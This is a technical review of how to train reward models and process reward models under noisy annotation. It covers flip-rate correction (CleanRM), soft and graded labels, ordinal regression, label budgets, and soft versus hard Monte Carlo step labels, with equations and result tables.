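CleanRM, which appeared in October 2026, replaces part of the guesswork with trusted labels. Pan and colleagues begin by splitting the expected loss on a noisy label into two parts. If $s$ is the score, $r^*$ the true label and $\rho(x)$ the chance that this label flips,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{noisy loss}] = \ell(s, r^*) + \rho(x)\left[\ell(s, 1-r^*) - \ell(s, r^*)\right].$$

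For cross-entropy, the difference in brackets is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. At a score of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, the second part adds 0.4 to the clean loss of 0.127. Ordinary training therefore penalises correct, confident scores in proportion to each example's flip rate. When the rates vary, this uneven penalty can change the order of the outputs.

The method has two stages. In the first, a network estimates the two flip rates for each output, $\mu(x)$ and $\nu(x)$, and uses them to convert the recorded label $r$ into an estimate of the true one:

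$$\hat r^* = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}.$$

With both error rates at 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. Neither value is a possible label, but the average of the converted labels is correct over many noisy labels. The network adjusts its rates until the converted labels match the trusted labels on similar outputs. In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy labels with the unbiased loss, now using separate error rates for each output and each direction of error.

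Pan and colleagues turned the ratings in three collections into yes-or-no labels, set aside 5% of the training labels as trusted, and corrupted the rest. To do this, they first trained a reward model on the clean labels. They then used its predicted probability for each output to set the chance that the output's label would flip, scaling these chances to a chosen average for each class. The table gives R-squared on clean test labels.

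| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased loss, one global flip rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, rates for each example | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM (unbiased loss, rates for each example) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

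Estimating an error rate for each example, rather than one global rate, made the largest difference. On HelpSteer, it raised R-squared from 0.100 to 0.343 with the same unbiased loss. The comparison is slightly unfair to the global version, which also had to use one rate for both classes although the simulated rates differed. The choice of loss mattered too. The unbiased loss did better than forward correction even though it can become negative. Training stopped early when results on held-out labels stopped improving, which may have limited this problem.

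Ordinary training did worst on HelpSteer, where it was less accurate than a constant prediction. The reported squared errors imply that about nine in ten HelpSteer test labels belong to the same class. With that imbalance, even a 20% flip rate would leave the smaller class with more mislabelled majority examples than true members. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three collections but not the lowest absolute error. This isn't a serious weakness, because a model can lower its absolute error by treating a 60% majority as certain.

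R-squared on UltraFeedback stayed above 0.47 even when the trusted set was cut to a fifth of its size, about 1% of the training data, and 20% of the labels outside it were flipped. The gain also carried over to a language model trained on the scores. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that model replied safely 79.4% of the time with CleanRM, 74.9% with TrainRef and 66.5% with the ordinary reward model.

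It is unclear how far these results would extend to human errors, because the simulated flip rates came from a reward model's own predictions, a pattern that a similar network can probably learn easily. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the trusted 5%, so it doesn't show how much the noisy labels contributed. CleanRM covers only pointwise labels, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons, which most reward models train on, to future work.

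Trusted labels also determine the flip rates only where there is a right answer. If the trusted set came from an expert who prefers practical replies to empathetic ones, CleanRM would treat annotators who prefer empathetic replies as mistaken and train the reward model to agree with the expert.

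## When do soft or graded labels reduce sensitivity to annotation error?

Correcting for label errors requires flip rates, which a developer has to estimate after collecting the labels. Annotators can provide some of this information if several of them vote on the same pair or if they rate how much better one reply is. The training target can then be a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how clear the case is. This limits how much any single label, including a wrong one, can affect the model. But soft targets can also introduce error if they are far from the true probabilities or if annotators mean different things by the same grade.

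### Where a soft target stops the scores

Let $d$ be the score gap in favour of the recorded winner and let $p$ be the target. The loss for the pair is

$$L = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

and its gradient is $\sigma(d) - p$. For a target below 1, this is zero at $d = \log(p/(1-p))$, and beyond that point training narrows the gap again. A hard target has no such point. The targets below are ones that *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives as an example for a four-level scale.

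| Label | Target | Gap at which the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Suppose 75% of people prefer reply B, but the only recorded label says that A is slightly better. A network that memorises a soft target of 0.75 for A has an average loss of 1.11 on new labels for this pair. If it memorises a hard target instead and reaches a probability of 0.99 for A, the loss is 3.46. The lowest possible loss is 0.56. The soft target therefore reduces the loss caused by the memorised error, but the network still ranks the pair wrongly.

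Uniform label smoothing also produces a finite gap, but the gap is the same for every pair. With graded targets, the gap is nearly 3 for clear pairs and below 1 for close pairs.

### Votes, stated strength and model estimates

The most direct way to get a soft target is to have several annotators vote. If two of three prefer A, the target is 0.67. But vote shares from a few people are imprecise. When 80% of people prefer A, a few annotators can easily be unanimous, which makes the target 0 or 1. At that 80% rate, the standard error of the vote share is 0.23 with three votes and still 0.10 with 16.

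Votes also contain the annotators' mistakes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests that if the flip rate is known, the developer can average the vote shares for the two answers, weighted by that rate. With 80% of votes for A and a flip rate of 10%, this gives $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. But random flips have already moved the share towards one half, so the formula works like further smoothing. Undoing the flips would instead give 0.875.

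Stated strength of preference can be collected from just one annotator per pair, but someone has to choose the number that each grade stands for. An annotator's strength of preference can also differ from the share of people who agree. In the MultiPref data described earlier, annotators significantly preferred opposite replies in 11% of pairs. A single label for such a pair would set a target of 0.95 for whichever reply that annotator preferred. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) checked the grades in HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons, against the choices of other annotators. Stronger grades predicted more agreement, but the levels were not evenly spaced and did not work as calibrated probabilities.

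A model can also estimate the targets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, although the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for that pair was −5.86.

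Wang and colleagues then compared held-out human labels with GPT-4's choices, in groups of 500 pairs sorted by average gap. The labels matched GPT-4's choices for 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the lowest. The soft target was the logistic function of the average gap. For the study-advice pair, this gives the recorded winner a target of 0.003, which in effect reverses the label. If GPT-4's choices are correct, reversing the labels in the lowest group would correct most of them but make about one in six wrong.

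With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on held-out data peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell, while with the estimated soft targets it stayed stable. The model trained with the ordinary loss reached a higher peak on the original held-out labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had supplied or confirmed. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to noise. If they are right, some of the noise must follow a pattern, because learning purely random errors in one set of labels cannot help a model predict another set.

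### Labels that change during training

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) has the reward model revise its own labels. It starts from an example with three replies whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first reply with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The first reply has a 73% chance of winning each comparison, so the 1,000 labels give a good estimate of its lead over the second. The single comparison with the third has a 27% chance of favouring the third. If it does, the loss is lowest when the third reply scores infinitely higher than the first, and a language model trained on these scores would always choose the third reply, even though its true reward is 0.

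Collecting more data doesn't help if rare comparisons remain rare. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-reply problem in which, with a probability of at least 9%, the fitted model's expected loss on fresh labels is arbitrarily high. A rough calculation gives a similar probability. If the rare pair turns up once on average, it turns up exactly once about 37% of the time, and 27% of 37% is 10%.

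In each pass of their remedy, the model learns from the current labels, and the algorithm then uses the model's predictions to turn the hard labels into soft ones. In the example, the 1,000 comparisons quickly bring the prediction for their pair close to 73%, and the labels for that pair settle there. The single comparison contributes a thousandth as much to the gradient, so the prediction for the third reply has hardly moved when its label starts to soften. The third reply's score stays close to its starting value, while the comparisons with the second reply raise the first reply's score above the third's.

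Zhu and colleagues report that the method produces better reward models than ordinary training, both in small problems like this one and with neural networks. It effectively ignores comparisons that are too rare to trust, but it may also ignore a correct preference for a refusal if that preference is rare. If a common error follows a pattern, the model learns it early and then adds it to the labels.

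### Margins, weights and thresholds

Developers have several other ways to use grades, and most don't limit the scores. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap $d$, giving the loss $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. The margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". This loss still falls as the gap grows, however large the gap is, and a larger margin strengthens the gradient that widens it. The HelpSteer2-Preference study discussed earlier instead multiplied the loss by a weight of 1 to 3. Weights give clear preferences more influence when labels conflict, but there is still no finite gap that minimises the loss on a memorised label.

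Geometric averaging multiplies the score gap $d$ by $2p-1$, giving the loss $-\log\sigma((2p-1)\,d)$. At a target of $p = 1/2$, the factor is zero and the pair has no effect, whereas a plain soft target of one half pulls the two scores together. For any other target, the geometric loss keeps falling as the gap grows, though more slowly for weak preferences.

Ordinal regression, the method in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learns from the data how wide a gap each grade represents. It assumes that an annotator perceives the true score gap $s$ plus some random error, and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. For grades from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about the same) to 3 (significantly better), six thresholds separate the intervals. The chance of a positive grade $z$ is

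$$P(z) = \sigma(\zeta_{z+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_z - s),$$

where $\zeta_z$ is the lower threshold of the grade and $\zeta_{z+1}$ the upper one, which is infinite for the top grade. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. For a true gap of 1.5, the model then expects "about the same" 30% of the time, "slightly better" 24%, "better" 20%, "significantly better" 18% and some degree of "worse" 8%. The loss is $-\log P(z)$ for the recorded grade.

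With fixed thresholds, the gradient for a middle grade is zero when the gap is halfway between its two thresholds, here at 1.5 for "slightly better". The top grade has no finite best gap because it has no upper threshold. If the thresholds can also move and a model has placed every pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the size of the thresholds. In their tests, thresholds and scores kept growing without the penalty but settled when it was added.

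The table compares the losses at a gap of 2. A positive number is a push in favour of the recorded winner, and a negative number is a push against it. The grades use the margins, weights, targets and thresholds given above.

| Loss | "Slightly better", model agrees | "Slightly better", model disagrees | "Significantly better", model disagrees | Best gap for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
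| Bradley-Terry | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | infinite |
| Margin | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.99 | infinite |
| Weight | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.64 | infinite |
| Soft target | −0.13 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.77 | infinite |
| Ordinal | −0.23 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.50 |

When the label is wrong and the model is right, a smaller push toward the label is better. Soft targets and geometric averaging weaken the push from a wrong "slightly better", but no loss in the table weakens the push from a wrong "significantly better" by much, and weighting triples it. Graded labels therefore protect a model best when annotators' mistakes are mostly on close pairs. Margins give no protection against wrong labels. Wang and colleagues found the same in training, where margins improved the reward model but its accuracy still declined in the later stages.

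### Tests of ordinal regression

*Beyond Binary Preferences* has the most extensive comparison of these losses. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models, each on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, RewardBench scores were 0.785 for ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds, 0.768 for weights, 0.754 for margins and 0.738 for soft targets. Ordinal regression beat all three alternatives in three of the six combinations on RewardBench and in four on RM-Bench. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

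Soft targets did worst on average, even though they limit the scores most clearly of the alternatives. Their fixed values may have been too far from the real probabilities. The ordinal model has an advantage here because it fits its thresholds to the data.

The researchers also compared the ordinal model with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, both trained on HelpSteer2 from the same Llama model. On RewardBench, the ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly and the Bradley-Terry model 433. In the pairs each model got wrong, the ordinal model scored the worse reply higher by 0.50 on average, and the Bradley-Terry model by 3.83. The paper presents the smaller margin as evidence that the ordinal model errs mainly on ambiguous cases. But the margins aren't directly comparable, because each model has its own score scale and the threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing all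 the Bradley-Terry scores by 7.6 would reduce its average margin to the same level without changing any ranking. The error count is better evidence because it doesn't depend on scale.

To test robustness, the researchers changed some of the HelpSteer2 grades and retrained the ordinal model. In one version they moved these grades up or down one level at random, and in the other they replaced them with random grades. The figures are average RewardBench scores.

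| Share of grades changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every grade by one level made no clear difference, but this is a mild error. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, and it never reverses a preference. Although the paper calls the change systematic, each grade was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors tend to cancel. The experiment didn't test the effect of an annotator who overstates every preference.

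Random replacement reverses a preference three times in seven. Changing 50% of the grades therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties, and the score fell by nearly nine points, a substantial loss. The test doesn't show whether an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have lost more, because none was trained on the altered data. Such a model might have done equally well with the one-level moves, since changing "significantly better" to "better" doesn't affect its yes-or-no label.

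The ordinal model also memorised grades, predicting the exact grade for 60.2% of its HelpSteer2 training pairs but only 29.7% of the test pairs. It still learned a good deal about preference strength, since it came within one level on 72.5% of the test pairs. The best of the other types of reward model, with thresholds fitted after training, came within one level on only 48.7%.

### Finer grades and average probabilities

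Graded labels can reduce random variation even when annotators make no mistakes. For this to work, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the number recorded for a pair, $Z$, must average across annotators to $p$, the share of people who prefer the first reply. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so every scale that meets this condition has the same expected loss and the same best solution. The scales differ in how much a single label varies around $p$.

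If 80% of people prefer the first reply in a pair, a yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A three-level label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 also averages 0.8, but its variance is 0.06. With levels a quarter apart, a label can be 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, which keeps the same average and lowers the variance to 0.01. A developer would have to average 16 yes-or-no labels to match the precision of one such label. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under their condition, graded labels never increase a model's ability to fit random variation in the labels compared with yes-or-no labels, and usually reduce it.

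This condition is hard to meet because annotators must report how other people would judge. Suppose they instead report their own preferences, and all of them find the difference slight. The 80% who prefer the first reply give it a target of 0.75 and the other 20% give it 0.25, so the average is 0.65. This counts the uncertainty twice, once in the grades and once in the disagreement between annotators, and the best gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the reply. That would give the grade a fixed meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's preferences, and they are usually asked for their own.

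In their experiments, a strong reward model supplied the true probabilities, and a program drew labels that met the condition exactly. They trained two small language models as reward models, with five runs for each kind of label. The figures show percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Label | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.7 | 82.4 |
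| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie label. On held-out pairs from the training collection, the differences were under one point, so finer labels mainly helped with unfamiliar data. The result shows how much graded labels could help under ideal conditions, but it doesn't measure how human grades would perform.

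A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Replacing a quarter of the clear-cut pairs with ties lowered Gemma's held-out loss from 6.48 to 0.60 and Llama's from 1.04 to 0.33, while accuracy barely changed. The finite-gap calculation predicts this, because a tie has a best gap of zero and so restrains the scores while providing little information about order. With ties alone, accuracy dropped to chance or below, because a model can fit every tie by giving all replies the same score. Some developers discard such data. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades, then merged the top two and dropped the rest.

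### Accurate probabilities and good replies

A loss that produces better probabilities does not always produce better text when a developer uses it to train a language model directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tested this with DPO. The soft labels came from the probabilities that Google's PaLM 2-L gave to each answer, averaged over both orders of the replies. On a data set of everyday plans, the model trained with hard labels wrote plans that beat GPT-4's plans 66.2% of the time. The rate was 35.7% with plain soft labels and 72.4% with geometric averaging.

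Yet plain soft labels were the best of the three, on average, at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. Hard labels gave 94.0% accuracy on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% on pairs that included plans from GPT-4 and 66.3% on pairs that included plans from GPT-3.5. The paper's explanation for the contrast is that plain soft labels keep the model close to the preference data, including any common but mediocre replies, and a model that always picks the most likely words may then produce one of them. A reward model only scores replies, so this drawback doesn't apply to it directly, and the prediction results favour plain soft labels.

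The study is weak evidence about annotation errors. Its hard labels came from rounding PaLM 2-L's probabilities, so they always matched the reply with the higher probability, whereas single human labels would often contradict the majority. PaLM 2-L also judged the results.

### Grades that mean different things

Graded labels on single outputs are again affected by differences in how strict annotators are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to give a probability for each quality level. The model can distinguish a reply that everyone would call "normal" from one that half would call "good" and half "bad", even though both may have the same average. But if one annotator's "good" is another's "normal", the spread of probabilities also reflects differences in how people use the words.

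*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that learns from ratings of simulated robots' behaviour but uses only the order of the ratings. In each step, R4 takes one example from every rating class, ranks the examples by predicted reward and penalises the squared difference between each rank and the rating. If examples with ratings of 1, 2 and 0 receive ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3 = 0.67$. Once the order is right, the loss is zero, so wider gaps between predicted rewards don't reduce it further. The loss is also bounded, because a rank can't be off by more than the number of classes minus one.

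The method's guarantees assume ratings without errors, but in a study with eight people it did better than an earlier method that pulls all examples with the same rating towards the middle of a fixed interval. The participants chose their own number of classes, between 4 and 12, and often gave different ratings to behaviour that was about equally successful. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant, so no model had to reconcile a 4-class scale with a 12-class one. A developer who pools ratings from many people, as most do for language models, doesn't have that protection unless the data record who gave each rating.

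Grades may also be less reliable for some prompts than for others. Khorasani and colleagues give each prompt a noise scale $q$, so that the chance of preferring the first reply is $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/q)$. If the true gap $r_1-r_2$ is 2, this chance is 88% at $q=1$ and 73% at $q=2$. Doubling both the gap and the scale leaves the chance unchanged, so yes-or-no labels can't separate them, and the researchers prove that one graded comparison per prompt can't either. They therefore predict the scale from features of the prompt and keep it between one half and 2. With margins and a length correction added, their method beat ordinary DPO in 65 to 68% of comparisons on HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by a reward model. The length correction may account for some of that gain.

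### Many single labels or fewer repeated ones

According to *Minority Reports* (2025), the usual way to control quality is to collect several labels for each task and take the majority. This discards information when annotators disagree, because a two-to-one vote becomes the same hard target as a unanimous one. Using the vote share as a soft target preserves this information.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) sets a budget of 12,000 annotations, which covers 12,000 examples with one label each or 4,000 with three. In a rough comparison using the large-sample rule from earlier sections, the single labels are worth more at flip rates of both 20% and 40%. At 20%, a model needs about 2.8 times as many labels as with clean data, so 12,000 single labels are worth about 4,300 clean ones. A majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, so 4,000 majority labels are worth about 2,500 clean ones. At 40%,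 the single labels are worth 480 clean ones and the majority labels 350.

This matches the conclusion of *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), which recommends labelling many examples once each when examples are cheap, labels are expensive and annotators are good enough. If examples also cost money, repeated labels can be the better choice. At a flip rate of 20%, three labels per example are better once a new example costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, which an expert-written prompt easily could. The calculation also leaves out memorisation, which repeated labels reduce.

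The benefit of repeated labels also depends on how the developer uses them. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of object detection in images, repeated labels were worth paying for only when the training method used each annotator's label separately. With ordinary methods, spending the budget on repeated labels instead of new images lowered accuracy slightly.

Another option is to spend the money on better annotators. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared high-quality labels with weak labels from a small language model, which cost a tenth as much. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and buying only high-quality labels worked best from $1,024. More weak labels stop helping once the model has learned all it can from them, including the weak labeller's consistent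 mistakes. Repeating those labels would not remove such mistakes.

A developer can collect one graded label per pair for most of the data and many per pair for a small random sample, then compare the average target with the vote share on each sampled pair. If 80% of annotators prefer the first reply but the average target is 0.65, the numbers assigned to the grades are too close to 0.5, and the developer can adjust them before training.

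## Do soft labels help critics that are trained on automatic labels?

Soft labels help critics that predict whether an attempt will succeed. They help less, and can do harm, when the critic has to find wrong steps, because an automatic soft label measures how often a particular language model reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. The strongest critics for finding errors come from methods that first remove or correct bad labels. Some of these methods then use soft labels for only part of the data.

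### Labels from sampled completions

A step-level critic needs labels for hundreds of thousands or millions of reasoning steps, too many for people to judge cheaply. Developers therefore cut each solution off after a given step, have a language model complete it several times, and compare the final answers with the known one. Most papers call this Monte Carlo estimation. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. Errors by the program that checks the final answers add further noise.

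Suppose a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 10% of completions succeed. The probability that all eight completions fail, giving the correct step a hard label of 0, is $0.9^8 = 0.43$. Its soft label averages 0.1. Now suppose a step is wrong but the completing model corrects the mistake 5% of the time. The probability that at least one of eight completions succeeds, giving the wrong step a hard label of 1, is $1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$.

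In general, if a completion succeeds with probability $v$, the soft label averages $v$ and the hard label averages $1-(1-v)^8$.

| Step | Success rate of completions | Average soft label | Average hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, difficult problem | 10% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Wrong, difficult problem | 5% | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Correct, easy problem | 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, easy problem | 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

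Both averages depend only on the completing model's chance of success. With enough data, a critic would therefore rank steps in the same order with either kind of label, and it would put the wrong step on the easy problem above the correct step on the difficult one. But hard labels spread low success rates further apart and push high ones closer together. With a threshold of one half, a critic trained on hard labels would accept any step from which more than about 8% of completions succeed, while one trained on soft labels would require 50%.

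Sampling more completions or requiring more successes reduces one kind of labeling error but increases the other. With 64 completions, the correct step on the difficult problem almost never gets a hard label of 0, but the wrong step gets a hard label of 1 in 96% of cases. Requiring two successes out of eight instead of one lowers the error rate for the wrong step from 34% to 6% but raises it for the correct step from 43% to 81%.

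*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers define a process reward model by the correctness of a step and others by the chance of eventual success. Under the second definition, the soft label is an unbiased estimate of the right target. *MM-PRM* (2025), which trains a critic for mathematics problems with images, argues for soft labels because the success rate also reflects the difficulty of the problem, so a threshold could mark a sound step as wrong. But soft labels reflect that difficulty too, and a critic trained on them would learn to give a sound step a score of 0.1 if the problem is hard enough.

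### Where the errors fall

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human judgements on the test split of PRM800K. The labels agreed with people on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. Using a larger model did not improve agreement. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. A stronger model more often reaches the right answer after a correct step, but it also recovers more often from a wrong one.

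The errors in these labels vary with how often the completing model solves the problem. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight completions from each step of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, a test set in which people have marked the first wrong step. When the model rarely solved the problem, the labels tended to place the first error too early. For a strong mathematics model, labels that placed the error too late were mostly on problems it usually solved, because it could correct a mistake until further mistakes accumulated. On problems that a model solved reliably, its labels were usually close to the right step, but often one or two steps late.

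Steps with very few successful completions deserve particular suspicion. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 565,096 solutions with 16 completions per step and hard labels. Only 3.6% of steps had a label of 0. They trained critics on three subsets, each a quarter of the data. The critic trained on solutions that mixed correct and wrong steps (average success rate 72%) did best. The one trained on the solutions with the lowest success rates (60%) came second, and the one trained on a random subset (86%) came last. The first two subsets had similar shares of wrong steps, 11.0% and 12.6%, so the team attributes the gap between them to unreliable positive labels. The low-success subset still beat the random one, which suggests that the extra examples of wrong steps helped more than the added noise hurt. A critic trained on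 a tenth of the data, chosen to favour mixed solutions with reliable positive labels, performed as well as one trained on the full data set.

### The Qwen comparison

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of label comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained critics with 7 billion parameters on labels from eight completions per step and evaluated them on two tests. In best-of-8, the critic picks one of eight solutions, and the score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer. In ProcessBench, the critic has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions.

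| Source of labels | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completions, hard labels | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| Completions, soft labels | 64.4 | 40.2 |
| A language model judging each step | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The third row comes from a separate run on 860,000 solutions. Hard labels from completions of the same solutions gave 65.9 on best-of-8 and 40.1 on finding errors. Choosing the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2 on best-of-8, so none of these critics was useful for picking answers. For finding errors, the source of the labels mattered a great deal, but whether they were soft or hard made no difference.

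The Qwen team then repeated the comparison on 3 million examples, before and after filtering. The filter kept a solution only if a 72-billion-parameter language model and the completions agreed on where the first error was. This left 1.5 million examples. Before filtering, critics trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally. After filtering, those trained on hard labels did much better on both tests.

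According to the paper, heavy noise had hidden the difference. A step is either correct or wrong, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes it harder for the critic to separate the two. The paper also blames the small number of completions, which makes the soft labels imprecise. This second reason holds only for some steps. At a success rate of 50%, the soft label has a standard deviation of 0.18, while the hard label is almost always 1. At 10%, the hard label varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.50 compared with 0.11 for the soft label.

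The filter probably accounts for much of the result, because it improves the hard labels much more than the soft ones. It checks the hard labels against a second opinion and discards solutions in which they look wrong, but it leaves the soft labels' values unchanged. For example, if the correct step from which 10% of completions succeed passes the filter, at least one completion succeeded, so its hard label is correctly 1. Its soft label still averages only 0.18.

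Two other features of the study favour hard labels. The team trained on hard labels with cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error in its first trials, and apparently in this comparison too, so the loss changed along with the label. In best-of-8, it also scored each solution by multiplying the scores of all its steps. That makes sense if each score is the chance that a step is correct, but it penalises a critic that predicts the chance of eventual success, because every step at which the outcome was still in doubt lowers the product. The team found that for critics trained on completions, the last step's score alone picked better answers than the product did.

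The team also tested thresholds for the hard label from one to seven successes out of eight. Results got worse on both tests as the threshold rose. In the example above, a higher threshold wrongly rejects more correct steps on difficult problems, and this harm may have outweighed the benefit of catching more repaired mistakes.

### Results in favour of soft labels

In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) found a small advantage for soft labels. Their critic has one output for whether the steps so far are correct and another for the chance of eventual success. The first output's labels came from a language model, and the second's came from completions. Changing the second output's labels from hard to soft raised best-of-N accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Both versions used squared error, so the loss does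 not explain the gain. This result is compatible with Qwen's, because the soft labels here trained an output meant to predict success.

*MM-PRM* also reports that soft labels worked better than thresholded ones, but it judged critics by how often they picked a solution with the right final answer. A critic can score well on that test by predicting success, which can be very different from checking the reasoning, as the Qwen results show. Among solutions that reached the right answer through a wrong step, a critic trained on Math-Shepherd, a public collection of completion labels, found the error in 3.8%. A critic trained on human labels found it in 38.2%, and the Qwen team's final critic, trained on filtered hard labels, found it in 53.9%.

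*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) gives a different reason for soft labels, which is that uncertain steps, with targets near 0.5, contribute weaker gradients. This is true only while the critic's prediction is also near 0.5. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is the prediction minus the target. If the critic gives a step a probability of 0.9, the gradient is 0.4 for a target of 0.5 and −0.1 for a target of 1, so the uncertain label has the larger effect. A soft target gives the critic a finite best logit, but it does not make the critic ignore a doubtful step.

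*Athena* (2025) ignores doubtful steps by keeping only the hard labels on which a weak and a strong completing model agree. This removes correct steps that only the strong model can finish and wrong steps that only the strong model can repair, without needing a separate judge. Labels that both models get wrong remain in the data.

### Ranking the steps of a solution

The losses so far score each step separately. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) instead train the critic to rank the steps of a solution. The ranking is based on how likely a good solver is to reach the right answer after each step. This probability rises over a run of correct steps, because each one leaves fewer opportunities for error, and falls over a run of wrong steps. It should also be much higher after any correct step than after a wrong one. The proof assumes that correct steps usually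 lead to more correct steps and that success is more likely from a correct state than from a wrong one.

Let $s_{c_1}, s_{c_2}, \ldots$ be the scores of the correct steps in order, and let $s_w$ be the score of a wrong step. For the correct step $c_t$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{s_{c_q}} + \sum_{w} e^{s_w+\zeta}},$$

where $\zeta$ is a margin and $s_{c_0}$, the score of the starting point, is fixed at 0. With one correct and one wrong step, and without the starting point, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin.

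The loss depends on absolute as well as relative scores, because the fixed starting point has its own term, which penalises any wrong step whose score is not well below zero. With a margin of 4 and a single wrong step, this term is 4.02 if the step scores 0 and 0.02 if it scores −8.

Li and Li trained critics on Math-Shepherd and had them choose among 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Three language models wrote the solutions. The figures are the percentage of chosen solutions that reached the right answer.

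| Loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| Squared error, hard labels | 38.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Ranking, margin of 4 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Ranking, no margin | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |

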